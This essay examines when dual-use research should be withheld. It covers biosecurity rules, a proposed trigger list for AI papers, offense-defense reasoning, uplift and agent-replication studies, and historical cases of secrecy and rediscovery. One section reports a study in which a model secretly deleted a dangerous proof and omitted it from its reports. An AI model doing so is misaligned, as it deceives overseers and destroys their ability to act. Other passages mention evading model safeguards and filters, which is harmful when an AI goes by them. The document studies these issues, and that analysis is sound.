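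The US policy on dual-use research covered 15 agents and seven experimental effects, which give only 105 combinations and keep the workload small. It would have caught the H5N1 experiments at the proposal stage. But any experiment outside those combinations escaped review, however worrying it looked. The mousepox experiment produced a virus that killed vaccinated animals, yet it would have escaped review because mousepox was not among the 15 agents. The policy also applied only to unclassified research with federal funding.

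In February 2013 the US health department added a stricter framework for a much smaller class of work. Its trigger was any experiment that the researchers could reasonably expect to make viruses carrying the dangerous H5N1 surface gene spread through the air between mammals. Such a project then had to meet seven criteria, all of them compulsory:

- The virus could arise through natural evolution.
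- The scientific question is highly significant for public health.
- No feasible, less risky method would answer it.
- The laboratory can manage the risk of an accident.
- It can also manage the risk of theft or misuse.
- The researchers expect to share the results broadly, so that global health benefits.
- The funding arrangement allows oversight of both the experiments and how the researchers communicate them.

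Epstein considers the first criterion the most important. Studying a virus that would almost certainly never evolve in nature offers little protection and makes the laboratory the only likely source of an outbreak. The sixth criterion matters more for publication. The department required researchers to expect to share their results, which moved much of the publication decision to the start of the project. A reviewer who thought the results would be too dangerous to share had a reason to refuse funding, so there would be no need to devise a system for redacting them later. The department also placed the final review above the agency that wanted to fund the work, reducing the kind of conflict of interest that had affected NIH's handling of the H5N1 papers. In August 2013 it extended the framework to H7N9.

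Both lists depend on what researchers can reasonably anticipate. In 2014, Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, defended such research against calls to curtail it. The group argued that the results are often unexpected, which makes the risks and benefits hard to assess accurately. This is also a good reason to go through the list again when the results come in.

### American rules from 2014 to 2026

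In September 2014 the government set out how universities and other institutions should oversee dual-use research, using the same definitions as in 2012. A month later it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, except for research urgently necessary for public health or national security. Federal laboratories had reported a series of accidents that year, including shipments of live anthrax that should have been inactivated. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department followed with a framework for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens that December.

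The May 2024 policy brought dual-use research and pandemic pathogens under one set of rules. Like its predecessors, it applied only to government-funded research, so it did not cover companies spending their own money. It required a project's benefits to justify the pandemic risk but, as Epstein points out, dropped the requirement that a virus could plausibly arise in nature. That was a loss, because reviewers can judge whether a virus might arise naturally more confidently than they can forecast the benefits of studying it.

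In May 2025, just before this policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. In the same executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, he told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Anyone starting such a project in late 2026 should therefore work from their funder's current terms rather than the 2024 text.

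### Why screens flag so little

Rappert (2014) reports in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that journals and funders applying these checks have rarely flagged anything. Editors at the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 manuscripts out of a sample of 16,000 for extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group found dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a British funder, flagged two applications for possible misuse between 2009 and early 2014, and turned both down because the science was not good enough.

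The low number of manuscripts flagged as hazardous could mean that such manuscripts are rare or that editors and scientists don't recognise them. Rappert found the number remarkable because American spending on biodefence research had grown by billions of dollars since 2001, much of it for the kind of work most likely to raise concern. The figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a publisher could find out by giving specialists a random sample of the manuscripts its editors had passed and counting how many they would have stopped.

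If hazardous papers are this rare, even a good screen will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 1 paper in 2,600 is hazardous, and a screen catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. Out of 74,000 papers, it would flag about 26 of the 28 hazardous ones and nearly 1,500 harmless ones. Specialists could probably review that many over four years, but after the first few hundred false alarms they would have to avoid clearing flagged papers without careful review.

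### A trigger list for AI research

AI developers already use something like a trigger list for their models. Several publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger protection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and describes safeguards fitted to what each model can do.

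Such thresholds are a poor fit for a paper. A developer can measure a finished model, add filters and switch it off, but a paper has no abilities of its own. Its effect depends on the models readers apply it to, and publishing it does not add the developer's filters to those models. An elicitation method might add little to a closely guarded model that is already above a threshold, yet raise a freely downloadable model from just below the threshold to just above it. The useful question for a paper is therefore whether a reader could use it with a model anyone can obtain to do something that previously required a model above the threshold.

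A list for AI papers could keep the two-part form of the 2012 policy, with one part for subjects and one for effects. The subjects could reasonably start with the three areas in OpenAI's framework. For the effects, the seven types of experiment that the US National Academies singled out, which Rappert sets out in full, have fairly close counterparts in AI. The counterparts in the right-hand column below are analogies, and no government or conference has adopted them as rules.

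| Experiment of concern in biology | Possible counterpart in AI research |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Defeating a safeguard that developers rely on |
| Conferring resistance to useful drugs | Making a harmful ability survive attempts to remove it |
| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless organism virulent | Bringing out a dangerous ability that a model had not shown |
| Making a pathogen more transmissible | Reducing the money, data or skill needed to produce the ability |
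| Changing which hosts a pathogen can infect | Carrying the ability over to other models, especially downloadable ones |
| Evading diagnosis or detection | Hiding the ability from tests or monitoring |
| Turning an agent or toxin into a weapon | Turning a model that gives advice into a tool that acts on real targets |

The fourth row shows why such a list should include subjects as well as effects. Reducing the cost of an ability is an ordinary aim of machine learning research, so a list of effects alone would flag much of the field. Restricting the list to dangerous subjects helps with a paper about finding software vulnerabilities, for example, but much less with a general training recipe. A recipe that makes small models better at programming probably also makes them better at attacking computers, though its authors may never have tested this. Biologists can look up the organism they are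 working on, but researchers developing a general recipe have no equally definite subject to look up.

An AI list would also go out of date sooner, because a method that produces nothing alarming with today's downloadable models may produce alarming results with next year's. A laboratory that has withheld a method, or cleared one but not yet published it, would need to repeat the check whenever a much stronger model becomes freely available.

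### What AI researchers do at present

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, recommended in 2021 that research leaders consider a project's possible consequences before the paper is ready. Since then, the clearest change has come later, when papers are submitted to conferences. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compared the 2026 rules of six computer security conferences and found that all six reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX Security has the most demanding rules and requires authors to identify who could be affected, weigh the harms, explain their decision to go ahead, and list either their mitigations or the remaining risks. Two others give only a sentence or two of guidance.

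These rules take effect when authors submit a paper, by which time a preprint and its code may already be online. Researchers who know they will have to answer the questions may still think about them while planning. A conference could encourage this by asking authors when they first considered misuse and what they changed as a result.

Happe and Cito also examined what authors had been doing, mostly before these rules existed. They collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks on computer systems to find their weaknesses. They found 35 by searching a database of published research and 19 by following citations of two early papers, which added preprints missing from the database. Happe scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the conference rules and the Menlo Report, a standard statement of ethical principles for computer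 security research, and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models scored the papers separately, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

Of the 54 papers, 31 (57 percent) mentioned that someone could misuse the agent. Only 8 (15 percent) reported a concrete countermeasure. The countermeasures counted were reporting a new vulnerability to the vendor, telling an AI developer about a way round its safeguards, restricting access to the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By contrast, 91 percent described precautions that kept the agent from causing damage during the experiment, such as running it on isolated machines.

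The size of the gap depends a good deal on what counts as a countermeasure. Counting ordinary security advice raises the share of papers with countermeasures from 15 percent to about a third, and such advice may be appropriate for the many agents that automate well-known attacks. Another 23 papers did not mention whether the code was available, and some of those authors may have withheld it for safety without saying so. Under Happe and Cito's most charitable assumptions, 70 percent of the papers involved some precaution.

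The survey therefore covers only what authors wrote down, and they may have done more. It does not show whether any of these agents has helped a criminal, or when the authors first noticed the danger. Because it leaves out papers whose main purpose is to measure what models can do, it offers only indirect evidence about research on elicitation methods.

Authors explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and stated a decision to go ahead in only 4 of the 54 papers. Authors who released their code or attack prompts mentioned misuse in 70 percent of papers, compared with 44 percent for those who did not. Perhaps people who release a tool feel more obliged to discuss its dangers. Either way, a paragraph acknowledging dual use is poor evidence that anyone considered holding something back. In nine papers, the authors reported getting round a model's safeguards but gave no sign that they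 had told the developer, so a finding of some use to defenders appeared as a detail of the method.

### When an AI system makes the discovery

All of these checks work only if research moves slowly enough for people to stop between stages. Groups of cooperating AI agents can search the literature, write the code, analyse the results and draft the paper in a single run. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, expect such systems to compress several stages of research at once. If no person sees the project between the initial request and the finished manuscript, nobody can notice a surprising result when it first appears. Operators therefore have to build stopping points into the system. For agents that run physical experiments, Jimenez and colleagues call for explicit limits on what the agent may do, records of what it did, and points at which a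 human must approve the next step.

An agent may also decide for itself what to report. Kezin, hronir and Chua tested this in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (November 2026). They told each of four models that it was an autonomous research agent and had made and verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation in the only message it could send, and was told that such reports often leak to the military. The prompt listed one main finding and two or three additional ones from mathematics, biology or physics. It never mentioned danger, weapons or misuse. The researchers used eight main findings in each field, five of them dual-use, and kept the additional findings the same.

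GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 percent of its reports. In 57 percent of the episodes it deleted the result and did not report it. In one mathematics episode it erased the only copy of a proof that large numbers can be factored quickly, a result that would break much of today's encryption. It then reported only the ordinary findings. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted anything and always disclosed it when they did.

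A careful human scientist might also keep a dangerous result out of a report that she expected to leak. Deleting it in secret is much harder to defend. Nobody can publish a withheld finding later unless somebody keeps a copy, and in this scenario nobody else was going to rediscover it. The people in charge also lose the chance to prepare. If fast factoring is possible, banks and governments need to replace their encryption, and they can't start if the only system to find the proof has erased it.

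The percentages don't measure how often this would happen in a real laboratory, because the models had not made the discoveries themselves and the scenario gave them no private way to consult a responsible person. A model that could raise the matter confidentially might well do so. The practical response is to provide a confidential channel and keep records the agent cannot delete, so that people can learn of a discovery even when the agent leaves it out of its report.

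When AI systems do report everything, the volume makes it hard to screen for hazards. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). A specialist who spent an hour checking each one for hazards would need about 18 working weeks. An automated first pass that wrongly flagged 2 percent would leave her about 14 to read, but she would be relying on it not to miss anything. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. That check can establish that a theorem is true but not whether it is hazardous, so a correct proof of fast factoring would pass.

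## Judging what publication would add for attackers and for defenders

A finding that matches a trigger list may still be safe to publish. The next step is to estimate its counterfactual contribution, which is what publication would give readers that they don't already have and wouldn't soon find without it. Attackers and defenders can read the same paper, so a researcher has to estimate the contribution for each group and compare the two estimates.

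*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors for judging how much publication would help attackers and defenders. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, saying that malicious people would build their own version anyway and that defenders have to study an attack to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments hold in other fields.

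Their framework deals with deliberate misuse. It leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of research, so a finding that does badly on every factor may still be worth publishing.

### What attackers would gain

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have had the knowledge anyway. Some could discover it themselves, and may then tell others. Researchers often also argue that another group is about to publish the same result, or that the existing literature already contains most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments. A researcher should instead ask which decision she would want the whole field to make, because if ten groups each decide to publish on the grounds that the other nine will, all ten will publish.

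An agreement among researchers to withhold findings is a good answer to the argument that other groups will publish anyway, because those groups can still decide not to, but it cannot withdraw what is already public. An author should therefore take into account what readers can find today, and be much more sceptical of claims about what they will find next year.

Attackers also have to notice a paper and understand it before they can use it, and they may need money, equipment and knowledge that it doesn't supply. Sometimes they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, for example by reading how a detector works and designing something it will miss.

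Together these factors mean that publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose five state laboratories could find a method unaided, 200 smaller groups could use it if somebody explained it, and 50,000 other malicious people could do nothing with it. Publishing the method mainly helps the 200 smaller groups, and an author who says that hostile governments already have it is considering only the five laboratories.

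What a researcher publishes affects which groups gain the ability to use the work. The scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, because skilled ones could write their own from the paper. A trained model's weights help people who couldn't afford the training.

### What defenders would gain

Defenders may already have the knowledge too. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about this one, but redundant when a technology has a single obvious misuse. The value of a new warning depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how much that solution costs to distribute.

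Publishing a software flaw after the vendor has had time to fix it tends to favour defenders. The vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Software flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well find one without the publication.

Publication helps defenders less when a flaw is hard to fix, as it can be with physical locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the dispute to how hard the flaw was to fix. Owners would have had to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, because publishing a centrifuge design doesn't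 help defenders build better bunkers against nuclear weapons.

Publishing software flaws also favors defenders less than it did in 2020. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how people abused the company's Claude models, lists exploiting newly patched flaws before users install the update among common criminal methods. AI helps criminals scan for vulnerable systems and break into them faster. Publishing a flaw still makes sense once most users have the patch, but those who update slowly now run a greater risk.

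### Why AI research may differ

AI misuse often exploits a social habit. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and checking every call for a synthetic voice would require surveillance and produce false alarms. In some cases the defenders are large technology companies, which are the most likely to have found the insight without the paper.

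"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The argument rests on a few examples, mostly of fake text and speech, not on measurements. It applies poorly to some newer AI research. For example, a method that helps a model find flaws in software can also help vendors find and patch them, so publishing it has some of the defensive advantages of disclosing software flaws.

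The table applies the factors to three cases. The middle column covers the 2011 bird flu experiments, and the last column covers an elicitation method that works on models anyone can download.

| Factor | Flaw in a common web browser | Mutations that let H5N1 spread between ferrets | Method that brings out a dangerous ability in AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often | Only with a good flu laboratory | Skilled AI researchers could, but few others |
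| Could they use it? | Easily, once someone writes attack code | Only with equipment and laboratory skill | Easily with the code, less easily from the paper |
| Would defenders learn something? | Yes, if the vendor had missed the flaw | Yes, though the US biosecurity board disagreed about how useful it was | Perhaps, though large developers may know already |
| Would they act on it? | The vendor has good reason to | Surveillance and vaccine laboratories would, with limited means | Companies that host models would, but many people who run copies might not |
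| Does a fix exist? | Usually, and it is complete | Partly, through vaccines and drugs | Partly, through filters on hosted models |
| Can the fix spread? | Quickly, by automatic update | Slowly, because people need doses | Quickly to hosted models, but not reliably to copies already downloaded |

The AI method falls between the other two because the last three answers for it depend on where the model runs. If the method works only on models that companies host, the developers can respond much as a software vendor would. If it works on downloaded models, defenders would have to protect whatever an attacker might use the model against.

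### The skill that a text leaves out

In biology, people argue most about whether attackers could use what they read. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argue that a published protocol is rarely enough. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire by working beside someone who has it.

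Much of their evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. When the Soviet Union set up anthrax production at a new plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, the staff had written procedures and help from experienced specialists, but still needed years to make the process work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also examines Iraq, whose state-funded programme made only crude weapons, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempted attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s caused no known casualties. She puts much of the blame on organisation, because secrecy and fear of the leaders kept people from sharing what they had learned.

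Vogel found the same dependence on skill in open research. In 2002 an American team announced that it had built poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence. Vogel learned that the work relied on a preparation that even people in an experienced laboratory found hard to make reliably, although many commentators had concluded from the announcement that anyone could now do it.

These histories are good evidence that a paper does not work like a recipe, but weaker evidence that it adds little. The Soviet Union did eventually get its weapon, and a reader who already runs a competent laboratory has much of the skill that Aum's members lacked. That reader is skilled enough to use the paper but not so skilled that they don't need it. The cases are also decades old, and nobody in them could show an AI system a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what had gone wrong.

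### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can supply the missing skill. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and let all of them use the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received no laboratory training beyond safety.

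The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models made no detectable difference on that measure.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. With AI, 69 percent of participants learned to grow cells, against 55 percent without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After seeing how few people finished, the team added a model that pooled all the tasks. They used it to estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a modest hindrance or more than a doubling.

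Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

The results both support and weaken the argument about tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn manual skills by watching. But experts had expected growing cells to be hard for that reason, and more than half of the novices managed it without AI or a teacher. Apparently, people can now learn from video some of what once required a mentor.

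The organisers removed problems that a real attacker would face by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work, and letting people do the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. The study also used models available in summer 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and this warning matters more in late 2026 because models are now much stronger.

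Both groups could read the open literature, so the trial measured what AI adds to published text. It did not measure what one more hazardous paper would add, which matters to anyone deciding whether to publish. The team also had to decide whether to publish its own work, and an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks before authorising publication.

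### Can an AI agent work from the paper alone?

In AI research, the skill needed to reproduce a method from a paper consists mostly of choosing settings, making software run and noticing when a result looks wrong. A coding agent can attempt all of this because none of it is physical work. If an agent can rebuild the method from the paper, withholding only the code keeps much less from attackers than the researcher thinks.

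Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested whether four AI agents could reproduce results from 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, usually from the least computationally demanding experiment that supported the central claim, and limited the agent's computing time. The agent succeeded if an experiment it ran itself came within a set tolerance of the published number. Another AI model judged the logs and outputs, ignoring the agent's own account, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders' verdicts.

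The best agent reproduced 41 percent of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27 percent for papers released without the weights and 15 percent, or 5 out of 33, for those released without code.

Those figures probably understate what a determined reader could do. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent only once per paper, and failed attempts used on average 29 percent of the available computing time, so most agents stopped early. They tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but three of the four they did test are relevant to an attacker because they can run on private machines, where no company watches for misuse. An attacker also doesn't need to match a published number, and on papers without weights, the strongest agent got at least a partial result in 22 of 33 attempts.

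The fall from 41 to 15 percent does not measure the effect of withholding code, because the groups contain different papers. Authors who release nothing may also write less complete descriptions. A better experiment would give agents the same papers with and without the code.

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, report much greater success. They required an agent to keep written records and pass outside checks before declaring a result finished, and barred it from using the papers' original code. In 12 runs on four papers, it matched all 158 of the results it had set out to reproduce. But the agent chose those results and wrote the rules for accepting them. The papers date from 2016 to 2023 and include well-known methods that were probably in the model's training data. Bilionis also co-wrote one of the papers. The experiment shows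 that organised record-keeping can enable an agent to work through a whole paper, but success in all 12 runs doesn't show how often an agent would succeed with an unfamiliar method.

AI agents reproduce research more successfully when they have more than the paper to work from. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports considerably higher success than earlier tests when agents receive the original code and data. Working from the paper alone isn't easy for human experts either. In *PaperBench* (2025), doctoral researchers in machine learning scored 41.4 percent on three papers after 48 hours, against 26.6 percent for an OpenAI model of the time. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a longer effort in which a researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64 percent, without the authors' code.

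Withholding code therefore still slows people down, and probably slows those with weak agents most. This protection will shrink as agents get better at reproducing methods from the paper alone. Better agents will also make more discoveries without any paper. The Goldilocks zone, where agents can use a published finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves, can thus grow at one end while it shrinks at the other. Whether a publication then adds more or less depends on which happens faster in its field.

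### Why the work doesn't reveal the intent

These judgments assume that one can tell attackers from defenders. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who spent several weeks in 2026 using Claude to plan work on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with it. The plan included introducing mutations linked to airborne spread and testing the mutated viruses in animals, and the researcher's group probably had physical access to samples of the virus.

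Judging by the plan alone, this could be a weapons project or an attempt to recognise the next pandemic strain early. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's published experiments had an aim similar to the second. Anthropic does not claim that the people in its biological cases intended harm, and describes them as working scientists.

The researcher's secrecy isn't conclusive either. Using American servers and an anonymous email account looks suspicious, but Anthropic doesn't offer its service in that region, so anyone there who wanted to use Claude for any purpose would have had to hide their location. It's reasonable for Anthropic to treat the combination of signs as a warning when deciding whom to serve, but it banned users in these cases partly for the evasion itself.

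Even researchers might not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic compares such cases with Biopreparat, the organisation behind part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of scientists believed that they were doing basic or defensive research, and some learned the real purpose only after a promotion. If asked about their intentions, they would have given sincere but misleading answers.

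In another case, a customer of an illicit reseller used Claude to draft a grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and its stated aim was to find a gene whose removal weakens the virus. The filters let the application through because of that aim, but the same knowledge would also show which gene to keep or transfer.

As Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic chose these cases, withheld the institutions and countries, and published while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Readers have to take the account largely on trust. It is still useful evidence that people who do dual-use research want AI help and will go to some trouble to get it, but not that the help was dangerous. The bird flu researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest class of models, and the company judged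 that these models did mostly clerical work.

Authors judging who would use a paper should consider that a defender may later become an attacker. A flu laboratory may use the paper for surveillance this year and for weapons development after a change of government.

### What withholding costs

Withholding a hazardous paper also prevents whatever good it would have done. Four such losses come up repeatedly, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

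The best-supported harm from withholding research is that outsiders can't replicate it. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers from ICML, a large machine learning conference. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, participants examined 2,226 papers, fully reproduced 266, and falsified or contested at least one claim in 23 percent. The 23 percent is rough, because an automated judge made these decisions and many of the checks were limited by missing materials and small-scale tests. Still, published claims fail often enough for outside checking to matter. *MLRC 2026* announces that NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has made reproducibility an official track.

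Outsiders can't replicate a withheld finding, so its authors may go on believing it for years even if it is wrong. The botulinum toxin mistakenly thought to be untreatable was a damaging example. But when outsiders confirm that a dangerous method works, they save an attacker the trouble of testing it.

It is easier to argue that secrecy duplicates effort than to measure how much. If three laboratories each keep the same training recipe secret, at least two have spent effort finding something that already existed. Some duplication is useful because independent teams catch each other's errors. In the ICML event, separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and everyone could see the conflicts. Laboratories that work in secret repeat work without this benefit because they never compare results.

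Withholding findings can also slow defences. This argument is strongest for software, where a vendor can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about, though a private warning to the vendor would solve that without publication. In biology, the evidence consists of a few cases such as the mousepox paper, and nobody can say how much later the drug research it prompted would have begun otherwise. The argument is weaker still where defenders can't do much about a threat once they learn of it. For example, Anthropic banned the accounts behind one platform that was serving virologists in unsupported regions and told governments and other AI companies about it, but the operator was back within days.

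The last drawback of secrecy is that safety research stays inside the companies whose products it concerns. It is hard to estimate how much useful research they are holding back, because outsiders can't see it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that outsiders need to know which projects a laboratory is running to hold it to account, and that openness lets them see this. Secrecy justified by safety can also protect a company's commercial interests. Even published findings can be hard to check when the evidence is withheld. In its own publication, Anthropic judged that Claude gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help. Independent virologists could test that judgement against the conversations, but releasing them might expose the researcher and spread the plan.

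## Estimating how much time withholding would buy

Withholding a research finding usually only delays its spread, because sooner or later another researcher makes the same discovery or someone who knows about it talks. The main thing to estimate is therefore the rediscovery time, meaning how long it would take someone else to make the finding independently. A delay of three years may give defenders time to prepare, but with a delay of three weeks, researchers give up the benefits of publishing for very little in return.

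Nobody can measure how long it will take others to rediscover a finding that is still secret. A researcher can only look at how long comparable secrets lasted, and the known cases range from days to more than nine years. She also has reason to distrust her own guess, because scientists competing to be first easily overestimate how many rivals they have.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Early in 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs what happened from the participants' papers and interviews with them.

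In February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that he might soon propose secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission and thought every nuclear physics laboratory was doing the same. Joliot's group believed it was competing with many others, though only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. In mid-March Joliot's group published the news that fission releases neutrons.

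The Columbia physicists found the same thing at almost the same time, apparently within days, but they were willing to keep the result quiet. The time gained by withholding it therefore depended on how long somebody outside an agreement would take to find it, which could have been much longer.

On 31 March Szilard's friends proposed an agreement by telegram. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support. Joliot refused. His group doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, expected copies to reach Germany anyway, and feared losing credit and funding. A mistaken press release had also led them to think the Americans had already announced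 the main result.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed. Weart thinks the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it would suit a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the number might conceivably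 have changed the course of the war.

Secrecy worked well here, but its success depended on a German mistake that nobody in New York could have predicted. Secrecy also misled allies. French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 had already settled on the same form of hydrogen, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice.

Weart's list of the discoveries behind the bomb shows how much rediscovery times can vary within one field. Between June 1939 and February 1940, scientists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor was possible if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons. But he credits the carbon measurement, and two other results from the spring of 1940 that led more directly to a bomb, to a single team or person each. Others took longer to reach some of these specific results. The sample is small,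 but it suggests estimating separately how long others would take to discover that something is possible and how long they would take to work out the details needed to do it.

In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit finally set up a voluntary system, without the government's help. American journals agreed to send papers on fission to his committee, which returned the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest among a few researchers. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates. By then *Physical Review* had printed one important clue to a bomb, from two Berkeley scientists who had not connected their work with fission.

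### How often two people find the same software flaw

Software offers thousands of cases to study rather than a handful. Some flaws are known only to people who intend to use them. Security researchers call these zero-day vulnerabilities because the vendor has had no days to fix them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016.

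These secrets lasted 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87 percent of the flaws in the collection in a typical 90-day period, 5.76 percent in a typical year, and 40 percent over the whole 14 years. The type of flaw, the platform and the availability of the source code did not reliably predict how long a secret would last, although the sample may have been too small to show a relationship.

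Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more frequent rediscovery. Of 2,679 flaws reported to the makers of four widely used programs, a second, independent party also reported 12.7 percent. The rate was 21.9 percent for the Android phone system, 14.0 percent for the Firefox browser and 10.8 percent for Chrome. It was 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, an encryption library, but that figure rests on 2 cases out of 57 and on incomplete records.

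Those figures come from the corrected version of October 2017. The team had at first trusted the duplicate labels in Google's database, but many of the reports labelled as duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The July version of *Taking Stock* also included a thought experiment about intelligence agencies, which suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The revision dropped the thought experiment, so that estimate is not safe to rely on.

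The two studies' findings differ partly because one tracks flaws reported to vendors and the other tracks flaws that a private group kept secret. Vendors fix reported flaws, which soon leaves nothing for a second person to find. This may help explain why only 10 of Chrome's 195 rediscoveries came more than six months after the first report. The private group left its flaws in place, so outsiders had years to find them. Ablon and Bogart also suggest that private groups and public bug hunters look for different flaws and use different techniques.

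Neither study measures how often adversaries find flaws and quietly use them, which is what a government or laboratory would most like to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which discusses how the US government decides whether to disclose flaws, points out that Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that became public. Secret use doesn't appear in such data until somebody detects it.

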